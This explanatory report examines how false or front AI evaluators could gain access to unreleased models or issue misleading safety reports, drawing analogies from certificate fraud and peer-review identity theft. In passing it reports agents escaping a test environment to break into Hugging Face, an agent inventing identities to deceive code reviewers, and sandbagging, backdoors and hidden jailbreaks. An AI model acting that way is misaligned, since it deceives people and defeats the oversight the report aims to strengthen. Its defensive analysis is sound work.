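# Impersonation of Accredited AI Evaluators and How Accreditation Can Resist It

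## What AI evaluators do and what accreditation means

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer of an AI model, that tests the model or audits the developer's safety practices. Developers cite its findings when they release a model, and governments and the public use them to judge how much to trust the developer's own account. Unlike ordinary users, some evaluators receive unreleased models, versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, internal documents and, since 2026, a workplace inside the developer's offices.

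A false evaluator is anyone who obtains that access or trust through a false claim about identity, accredited status or who controls the organisation. It may be an impostor, which claims an identity or status it does not have, or a front organisation, which exists and may hold a genuine registration or accreditation but conceals who controls or funds it. The relying party is whoever acts on the claim, such as a developer that grants access or a regulator that reads a safety report.

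Accreditation, one defence against impersonation, is formal recognition, after an assessment, that a body is competent and impartial for a stated range of work. No confirmed case of anyone impersonating an accredited AI evaluator is known, which is unsurprising because the status barely exists yet. Much of the evidence on how such deceptions work therefore comes from older accreditation systems, and applying it to AI requires inference.

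### The evaluators and their tests

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Several of the best known are specialists. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms doing similar work include Irregular in cybersecurity, Goodfire in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and the consulting group Accenture, through its AI business Faculty.

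Governments also run their own evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. Both countries belong to an international network of ten members, which changed its name in late 2025 (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). CAISI had changed its name earlier that year, so even an attentive developer may not recognise every official name.

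Evaluators test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 covering long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Some of evaluators' work examines the company as well as the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its type.

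This report uses an invented evaluator, Larkfield Labs, as an example from here on. Larkfield has twelve staff and tests whether AI models can break into computer networks. It builds a replica of a company's network, gives the model tools and an objective, and lets it try many times. The staff count the successes and read the logs to see where the failed attempts went wrong.

If Larkfield used the public version of the model, it would mostly learn how often the model refuses. A developer that wants to know what the model can do therefore supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. In August, OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for lowering safeguards in some outside cyber tests. In the same statement, it disclosed that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during recent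 tests by two outside partners. Early access matters because an evaluator who starts after release can only find dangers that the public already faces.

### Three depths of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. It combines these categories with the information and time an evaluator receives to define three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

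With black-box access, Larkfield can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), but it can't see the model's internals. AL1 combines this access with limited information, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures, and at least 20 business days of testing. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is a real example of black-box access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will query a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read raw chains of thought. They will also see internal evaluations and transcripts of earlier runs, which is much more information than AL1 requires.

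Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of the model's internals. Larkfield might receive log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text. Suppose the model would write a working exploit once in ten thousand attempts. A sample of a hundred answers will probably miss it, but the log-probabilities can show that the model is able to write it. Larkfield might also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on Larkfield's own data, to see whether this brings out a hidden skill. AL2 includes both, along with a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this level of access when they gave the British and American government institutes classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work.

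White-box access, the deepest level, covers activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes), gradients (which show how changing each part would alter the result) and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator chooses. Larkfield could check the activations for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in the test. AL3 adds full internal evaluation reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days.

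When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper on access levels in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI, which lets Goodfire's researchers analyse model internals, looks like a first example. However, the published terms give little detail beyond the phrase "deep access", an objection Mother Jones raised in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

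Definitions of white-box access also differ on whether to include the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Hurel and colleagues include them. The January paper allows for white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so Larkfield could study the inside of the model without receiving a copy.

Practice often falls below even the lowest level. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four.

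### The pledges of autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated on site for six days but could not query the model involved. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

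In late September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

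Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared six days after Amodei's pledge and states that each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October. The update also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations.

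Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they assess. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to business customers. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers give it access and usage credits, and critics have questioned its personal ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. People therefore disagree about which evaluators are independent, even when the evaluators are well-known organisations that nobody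 suspects of being fronts.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

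According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, which is less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack channels and may talk only to certain staff. Still, the pilots give more outsiders closer access to unreleased models than before, and each developer decides for itself whom to admit.

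### Who checks whom

Larkfield could have undergone any of four kinds of check, which people outside the field easily confuse. The table shows who does each one.

| Check | Who checks | Whom or what | For what | What Larkfield could then claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The evaluator | Competence and impartiality within a stated scope | "Accredited to test language models for network intrusion" |
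| Certification | A certification body | A product, a person or a management system | Conformity to a written standard | "Our information security management is certified" |
| Registration | The keeper of a list | The applicant | Whatever the list's rules require, which may be only a completed form | "We are on the register" |
| Developer's vetting | The developer | An organisation or named staff, for one engagement | Suitability for that engagement | "This developer has cleared four of our staff" |

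None of these substitutes for another. Larkfield's security certificate would give a developer some reason to think that Larkfield stores files safely, but not that its hacking tests are any good. An entry on a register might show only that Larkfield applied. Accreditation comes closest to showing what a relying party usually wants to know, but only within its scope, meaning the exact activities that the accreditation body assessed. If Larkfield is accredited to test the security of ordinary office networks, that accreditation does not cover experiments on an unreleased AI model. Hurel and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluating a frontier model and conformity assessment, which checks a deployed AI system against the requirements of its sector.

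A certification body may itself be accredited. In that case, the accreditation body has checked the certifier, and the certifier has checked Larkfield. Someone who wants to rely on the certificate then has to confirm both the certifier's accreditation and Larkfield's certification.

Developers' vetting of evaluators is the check that demonstrably operates today. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones treats such a veto as evidence that the assessments are not independent, and the worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses its examiners can avoid the ones likely to cause it trouble. But the veto also lets OpenAI reject impostors before they gain access. A developer that gave it up would need someone else to establish who the evaluators are, and an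 accreditation body could do part of that job.

### Whether accredited AI evaluators exist

Accredited AI evaluators mostly don't exist yet. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must contain. Anthropic made a similar point in September about what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report. This evidence is indirect, but it matters because an accreditation body needs an agreed standard to assess applicants against. Evaluation methods are also unsettled. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

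Two existing arrangements resemble accreditation but fall short of it. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. But Scale was to develop the criteria jointly with the institute, and the announced tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, not dangerous capabilities. The other arrangement is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Evaluators such as SecureBio and Transluce report on their own working conditions, which is useful but is not an outside judgement of their competence.

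The conditions that Transluce published for its work at OpenAI cover access, payment, staff selection, the handling of disputes and publication, but they do not mention accreditation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, and accreditation could one day serve as proof of those qualifications. For now, anyone who tells a developer they are an accredited evaluator of frontier models is making an unusual claim, and the developer should ask which body accredited them and what the accreditation covers.

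## What a false evaluator could gain

A false evaluator may want access to a model, or it may want the authority that an evaluator's report carries. It has to deceive the developer to get access, whereas exploiting the authority means deceiving the report's readers, which may require only the public version of the model, or no model at all. A developer has a strong reason to catch someone seeking access to its model, but much less reason to expose someone who publishes flattering reports about it. Nearly all the evidence concerns access.

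### How RUSI maps the risks of access

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a report on what can go wrong when outsiders test closed frontier models. Its authors, Hurel and colleagues, held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted some experts individually. They heard from 39 people in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and asked participants and other specialists to review drafts. Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project, but the authors argue against blanket restrictions on evaluators.

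They sort the risks into seven categories. The table's last column applies each category to a false evaluator, using hypothetical examples.

| Risk category | Meaning | How a false evaluator might be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs | It saves answers in bulk during its "tests" |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | It asks for training documents as background |
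| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model so that it behaves differently from what the developer intended | It uses fine-tuning access to plant a hidden trigger |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | It keeps the prompts that worked and reports only the failures |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information leaks through error or poor protection | It leaves transcripts on an unsecured server |
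| Credential compromise | Someone uses login details taken from a third party that has access | It steals a genuine evaluator's key |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it | It goes on using an account that nobody closed |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. In a grid called the Access–Risk Matrix, they rate how much each kind of access an evaluator might receive, such as queries, internals or test results, contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps the attacker, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited.

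A rating therefore describes how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how many attackers will try. The paper bases the ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and calls them indicative. It also acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that outsiders often cannot tell which have already happened, because developers disclose so little.

### Copying the model

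The matrix rates model theft through ordinary queries as medium. In this technique, called distillation, the copier sends a model many prompts and trains a weaker model on the answers, without needing access to the original's weights. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale illegitimate distillation. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says such developers get it through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the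 distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

These findings come from Anthropic, which also used them to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. OpenAI similarly told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a site on law and national security. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, so OpenAI's complaint adds only some support.

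The fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which may explain why the copiers needed so many. A single false evaluator would struggle to match the largest campaign, MiniMax's. If the hypothetical Larkfield Labs were a fake with 20 business days of access, it would have to run 650,000 exchanges a day to reach that total. Matching DeepSeek's total would take only 7,500 a day, which could pass for a busy round of tests.

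An evaluator's access would also make each exchange more useful to someone copying the model. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training data for a reasoning model. Some evaluators receive the raw chain of thought directly. Those with grey-box access may also see log-probabilities, which a copier can use to learn how the model ranked the words it did not choose.

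Evaluator status would also help an impostor hide attempts to copy a model. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts focused on one narrow ability. Larkfield's honest work looks much like that, because it repeatedly gives a model the same kind of network to attack. A developer that exempted its evaluators from the usual alarms would remove one of its better defences against copying.

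None of this makes the February case one of evaluator impersonation, since Anthropic does not describe anyone claiming to be an accredited evaluator or receiving an evaluator's special access. The closest connection is Anthropic's remark that the routes fraudsters most often exploited to set up accounts were educational accounts, programmes for security researchers and offers to startups. Someone who joined a security research programme under a false identity would have done something close to posing as an evaluator, but Anthropic does not say how many accounts came through that route.

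The matrix rating for model theft rises to high when the outsider can read the model's internals. Someone who can export the weights has the original model and doesn't need to train an imitation. The rating matters most where the developer lets the weights leave its servers, since white-box work through an interface exposes much less.

Weights also cannot be recalled once they are public. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting what they could do with it, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, and their account does not involve a false identity. But it shows that an impostor would only need to be approved as one recipient among many for long enough to download a file.

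### Fewer safeguards and a list of weaknesses

A fraudulent customer gets the same model as other customers, with the same refusals, but evaluators often test a model with lowered safeguards. Anthropic describes this practice as standard for cybersecurity evaluations in its account of four incidents that occurred during such tests. The matrix rates jailbreaking through queries as high on the assumption that the attacker has to defeat the safeguards, but a false evaluator could receive a model on which the developer had already switched them off.

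A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives an idea of what such a model can do. The institute lowered the safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave them internet access and ran 122 cybersecurity challenges, according to *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026). In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious one, an agent invented several identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, but a false evaluator with the same model could give it that instruction.

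An impostor could also gain test results. The matrix gives evaluation data a medium rating for its help with jailbreaks, because the results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. Suppose Larkfield finds a prompt that gets an unreleased model to write working attack code. An impostor could leave the prompt out of the report and use it on the public version after release. The medium rating seems right for someone who only reads the results, since they still have to carry out the attack and the developer may have fixed the flaw by then. It seems too low for an impostor who ran the tests and hid a flaw, because the developer wouldn't know to fix it.

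Some evaluators see far more than their own results. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation of the four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. An impostor in that position could read about failures it would never have found by itself.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. An attacker with that permission could remove safety controls or insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. A false evaluator's changes would put the public at risk only if they reached the version that the developer releases. If Larkfield fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer later deletes, any backdoor in that copy is deleted too.

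### Stolen keys and borrowed access

The RUSI report has no separate category for impersonation. The closest is credential compromise, in which someone steals a genuine evaluator's login details, for example by phishing. An impostor who deceives the developer at the application stage doesn't need to steal a login key, because the developer issues one willingly. Most of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend against stolen credentials, such as hardware security keys, would then protect the impostor's account just as well.

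A front organisation fits the categories even less well. It has its own staff and account, and perhaps a signed contract, so a search for stolen credentials would find nothing. The report lists "compromised third-party evaluators" among the actors who might exploit access that stays open too long, but it does not discuss how an evaluator becomes compromised or who might secretly control one.

In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, a real evaluator, that let them run public AI models (METR, 2026). After an investigation with its security consultants, METR believes the theft exposed no sensitive information. The key apparently gave the attackers little that a paying customer could not buy. Stealing a key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious, and evaluators of METR's standing sometimes hold such keys.

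The incident that comes closest to a misuse of evaluator access happened the following month. It involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, quotes more of the article under the same headline and explains how the group gained access. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through work for a contractor. The group then guessed where Mythos was located online, using details of Anthropic's naming habits that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup.

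The group said it wanted to play with new models. It avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Most of this account comes from one unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) added that the group still had access when the story broke, but it too was relaying Bloomberg's reporting, so the later articles do not independently confirm the details. The best first-hand evidence is Anthropic's statement to CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and said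 it had detected no breach of its own systems. Two searches found no published result of that investigation.

If the account is accurate, the incident was a misuse of real access rather than evaluator impersonation. The contractor existed, the person did evaluate models for it, and the permission was genuine, but that person exceeded it and let others benefit. If, as SiliconANGLE says, the group used the contractor's credentials, its other members may have looked like an authorised tester to Anthropic's systems. But nobody is known to have falsely told Anthropic that they were an evaluator. A check on the contractor's identity would probably have found nothing wrong, so stronger identity checks alone would not have prevented the incident.

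### What a false report could do

Hurel and colleagues list reassuring people among the main functions of outside evaluations, along with confirming the developer's results, adding testing capacity and finding new risks. They also point out that evaluations can help a developer comply with its own safety framework and with external rules. A false evaluator could supply the reassurance without doing the tests. No case of a forged or planted AI evaluation has come to light, so the scenarios here are hypothetical, though plausible.

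A bank choosing an AI system to help run its computer network might receive a report from the vendor in which an evaluator called Larkfield Labs concludes that the model will not attack anything outside its assigned task. The vendor may have written the report itself and put Larkfield's name on it, or it may secretly own Larkfield. The bank can't easily tell. It has no access to the version that Larkfield supposedly tested, and gaps in the report would not seem suspicious, because genuine evaluators also withhold dangerous findings and confidential details. The bank must therefore judge the report largely by the evaluator's name and any claim of accreditation.

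The same document could mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a developer has arranged an independent evaluation. This might do more damage, since the regulator's acceptance would reassure buyers who never read the report. Few people would be able to object. The vendor's staff know that nobody ran the tests, but they benefit from the lie.

A false evaluator could also harm a developer with a hostile report. A rival, or an investor who had bet against the developer, could announce just before a release that Larkfield had found the model would attack hospital equipment. The developer would reply that it had never authorized Larkfield to test the model. That reply would not refute the claim, because anyone can test a public model without its developer's permission, and some of the most useful criticism comes from people who do. The developer would have to work out what Larkfield had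 supposedly done, repeat it and persuade others to believe the result, and customers might leave before it finished.

If an impostor had used Larkfield's name, the real Larkfield could disown the report within hours, but if Larkfield were itself a front, it would stand by its findings. Those findings might be partly true, since a front could run real tests and publish only the results that suited its owner. A buyer who repeated the published tests would get the same results and still have a misleading picture of the model.

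A false evaluator could also use a good reputation to gain access to unreleased models. It might publish competent reports on public models for a year and then apply to test an unreleased one. Honest newcomers establish themselves the same way, so a developer that refused everyone with a short record would shut them out too.

### The state of direct evidence

Two searches for a confirmed case of a false AI evaluator found none. The nearest result was the AI Security Institute's test, in which the false identities belonged to an AI agent. Two searches are not many, and a real case might never become public. Hurel and colleagues note that developers disclose few incidents and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them. A developer that discovered it had admitted an impostor would embarrass itself by disclosing it, and it would not detect a successful front organisation at all.

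It is also quite possible that nobody has tried. The field is so small that developers probably know many of the people involved, and a stranger asking for an unreleased model would stand out. In the publicly known incidents, attackers succeeded by using false customer accounts, a stolen key or a contractor's existing permission, all of which are easier than creating a fake evaluator. These conditions may change as the field receives more money and developers begin to admit people they have never met, some with nearly the same access as employees.

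## Forged certificates, borrowed identities and bogus accreditors

Fraudsters in product testing, finance and scientific publishing have long posed as approved bodies or trusted experts. They do this in four main ways. They can claim an accreditation that they do not hold or that does not cover the work. They can copy the name, staff or website of a genuine evaluator. They can present a certificate from an accreditor invented for the purpose. Or they can send the relying party to a counterfeit register that appears to confirm the false claim.

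| Deception | What is false | What the relying party sees | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of accreditation | The status or its scope | A certificate, a symbol or a line on a website | Whoever displays the symbol has permission, and the accreditation covers this work |
| Borrowed identity | Who is making the claim | A real evaluator's name, accreditation number or staff | The people using the name belong to the organisation |
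| Bogus accreditor | The authority behind the certificate | A certificate from an official-sounding body | A body that calls itself an accreditor has the competence and standing to be one |
| Counterfeit register | The record that confirms the claim | A search result that lists the evaluator as accredited | The website belongs to the keeper of the real register |

A developer that looks up an evaluator on the accreditor's website will catch a simple forged certificate. The lookup won't catch an impostor who uses an accredited evaluator's name, because that evaluator's entry is genuine. If the accreditor or the website is fake, the lookup will make the developer more confident in a false accreditation.

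### Claims of a status never granted

UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, launched an online service called CertCheck in June 2022 so that buyers could look up accredited certificates for management systems, such as a company's procedures for quality control. It has since learned of several counterfeit certificates and of organisations that falsely claim its accreditation or an affiliation with it. UKAS's *Buyer beware!* names eight of these organisations. UKAS places six of them in China but does not know where any of the eight has its actual offices. It advises businesses to treat their certificates with extreme caution. A fraudster can evade this warning by choosing a name that isn't on the list.

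Eight is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, used to run a database of accredited certificates called CertSearch with an Australian company. According to IAF (2024), the CertSearch team was detecting an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year. *IAF CertSearch API* (Johnston, 2025) puts the number of certifications in the database at more than 3.2 million, from over 2,400 certification bodies. The CertSearch team also ran the service that buyers would use to find fakes, so it had a reason to prefer a high estimate. The estimate covers certificates that companies show their customers, and it can't be turned into a rate for evaluators. Still, it suggests that forging proof of conformity is routine wherever buyers demand such proof.

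Some false claims of accreditation were true when first made. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation*, a public list kept by an American accreditation body, includes a food laboratory in Istanbul that went on using the IAS mark after IAS cancelled its accreditation in September 2025. ANAB, another American accreditor, published a similar notice in June 2023 about a laboratory in Washington State whose accreditation it had suspended two months earlier. In such cases the laboratory may still have a genuine certificate, since an old PDF stays the same when the accreditor withdraws its approval. An AI developer could be misled in this way if it checked Larkfield's accreditation when Larkfield applied but not again when the work began eight months later.

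IAF (2025) defines counterfeit certificates broadly in its guidance for accreditation bodies. The definition covers documents that present an expired certificate as current or overstate a certificate's scope, and certificates from a certifier that never carried out the necessary audit. A forensic examination would find nothing wrong with a certificate of the last kind, because the certifier really issued it.

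### Real certifiers outside their scope

The best-documented abuse of scope comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. European Union rules require an officially designated company, called a "notified body", to check respirator masks before they go on sale. Manufacturers then print the CE mark and the notified body's four-digit code on the product. Each notified body may assess only the kinds of product in its designation.

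*Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020) is an investigation by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, and 16 European media partners. The reporters collected certificates that sellers had used for protective equipment and verified at least 66 that the Italian firm ECM had issued that year. ECM was a real notified body for radio equipment and some medical devices but had no designation for protective equipment. In at least 10 of these cases, the goods later prompted safety alerts or failed to meet minimum test requirements. The reporters also verified at least eight certificates from ICR Polska, a Polish notified body for machinery and radio equipment. Sellers used misleading documents from these and other companies in at least 19 countries.

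The ICR Polska certificates stated that a product met European requirements and added, in smaller type further down, that they did not confer a valid CE mark. Some sellers forwarded such documents to hospitals and towns in files labelled "CE certificates". ECM told the reporters that its certificates were voluntary, that its Chinese customers knew they still needed a notified body, and that it was not responsible for misuse. This defence has some merit, since a buyer who read the small print would have learned the truth. But Accredia, which oversees Italy's notified bodies, censured ECM in early April for documents designed to "artfully instil" the belief that they complied with European law. Nearly three weeks later, ECM offered a potential customer a "secondary verification of CE conformity" for 20,000 euros. A compliance consultant told OCCRP that European rules contain no such procedure.

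Forgers soon began to copy these papers, which had no legal force even when genuine. The Lithuanian city of Klaipeda bought 30,000 masks that came with a forged ICR Polska certificate, and the municipality said the document had convinced its procurement specialist that the masks were safe. ICR Polska's online checking service did not distinguish certificates the company had invalidated from ones it had never issued. False certificates were also a problem for certifiers with the right designation, such as BSI, a large British certifier. BSI's *Warning* told buyers that manufacturers were using false certificates to sell medical masks, and urged them to verify any certificate that appeared to come from BSI.

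The figures of 66 and eight are minimums. Reporters gathered only the certificates they could find, so nobody can calculate from them what share of masks came with misleading papers. The circumstances were also unusual, because hospitals and town councils that had rarely bought respirators needed thousands within days, and few of their staff knew what a notified body was. A developer deciding whether to show an outsider an unreleased model has fewer applicants and more time to question them.

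Readers of an evaluator's report are in a position more like the hospitals'. Suppose Larkfield holds a genuine accreditation for testing the security of office networks and publishes a report on an AI model with the words "accredited testing laboratory" on the cover. The description is true and nothing has been forged, but a bank's procurement department would probably assume that the accreditation covers the AI tests. Larkfield might not intend to mislead anyone, which makes such a claim harder to punish than a forged certificate.

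### Borrowed names, numbers and people

Two organisations on UKAS's list use names close to those of real certifiers. UK INSPEC International Co Ltd, which claims offices in Taipei and Hong Kong, has no connection with INSPEC International Ltd of Salford, which UKAS has accredited. Certification Europe (Hong Kong) Limited has no connection with Certification Europe (UK) Limited, which held UKAS accreditation until November 2021. A buyer who searched for either name in a hurry could find the real company and check no further.

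Impersonators can use another organisation's number as easily as its name. IAS reports that an Indonesian organisation had a fraudulent certificate bearing customer number TL-222, with which the organisation had no association. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calls the equivalent in finance a "clone firm". The FCA's *Ox Global Investments Limited Ltd (clone)* explains that fraudsters may mix an authorised firm's name and reference number with false details. A customer who looks up the number finds a real, authorised firm, and may not notice that its telephone number differs from the one the fraudsters gave.

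A fraudster can copy an entire website in the same way. The Hacker News' *Nine-Year Fraud Campaign Clones Russian Company Sites to Steal Advance Payments* (2026) describes nearly 100 counterfeit domains that the Russian security company F6 traced, the earliest from 2017. The fraudsters posed as Russian manufacturers, logistics firms and banks to collect advance payments for goods that did not exist. In one early case they copied a fertiliser company's site almost perfectly, changing only the bank and contact details. They sometimes hired sales representatives who did not know about the fraud and who passed customers to a "senior manager" for the final stage of negotiations. One company in Azerbaijan lost an estimated $150,000 in April 2025.

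Nobody in that campaign claimed to be accredited, and the account comes from a company that sells security services. But the method would suit someone posing as an evaluator. A copy of Larkfield's website would show real staff, real publications and a real accreditation number, with only the email address changed. A developer could check everything else on the site and find no error, so the developer would need a way to reach Larkfield that did not come from the site or the applicant.

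Personal identities are harder to verify than company names, as organisers of AI conferences have found. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok et al., 2025) reports an investigation by staff of OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that manages peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops. The staff examined several AI conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 profiles with fake identities among reviewers and the senior reviewers who supervise them.

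To get favourable reviews of their own papers, the dishonest researchers signed up as reviewers under the names of other real researchers. They gave the real person's employer and publications but an email address they controlled. The conference organisers looked at the publication record and saw a qualified reviewer. The impostors then tried to get assigned to papers they had submitted under their true names, for example by expressing interest in them, and reviewed them favourably when they succeeded. Some created several false reviewers to improve their chances.

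All 94 profiles had a verified email address, meaning that the holder had clicked a confirmation link sent by OpenReview. Of the addresses, 92 belonged to the domains of reputed universities and two to those of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create additional addresses, and in many of the cases the fraudster had used this to obtain one that resembled another person's name. The organisers took the email check as evidence of who the applicant was, but it established only that the applicant controlled the address.

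Shah and colleagues do not report how many profiles the staff examined or how they chose them, so the 94 cases do not yield a rate, and the count excludes anyone who escaped detection. Conference reviewing also differs from AI evaluation. A large AI conference may receive tens of thousands of papers and have to assign a comparable number of reviewers within a few days. Developers deal with a few dozen evaluators at most, negotiate contracts with them, and can vet named staff. Someone pretending to be a well-known METR researcher would probably fail as soon as a person who knew the researcher joined a call.

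The comparison holds better for people a developer may never have met, such as Larkfield's newest employee, a subcontractor who joins for one project, or the staff of an evaluator from a country where the developer has no contacts. The developer might well rely on a published CV and an email from the right domain, as the conference organisers did. Many conferences also import last year's reviewers automatically, so an impostor who gets in once can receive invitations indefinitely. A developer that reused its list of approved testers would have the same problem.

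Shah and colleagues suggest tying a reviewer's identity to something harder to steal by checking that the reviewer's earlier papers came from the same account or email address. They also recommend looking more closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline, and having established researchers vouch for new ones and face consequences if they vouch for a fraud. Vouching ought to work well among AI evaluators because so many of them know each other, but it would favour people who already have friends in the field. It would also fail against collusion, which is a known problem in peer review. Shah and colleagues describe dishonest researchers who team up and review each other's work favourably.

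### Accreditors that nobody recognises

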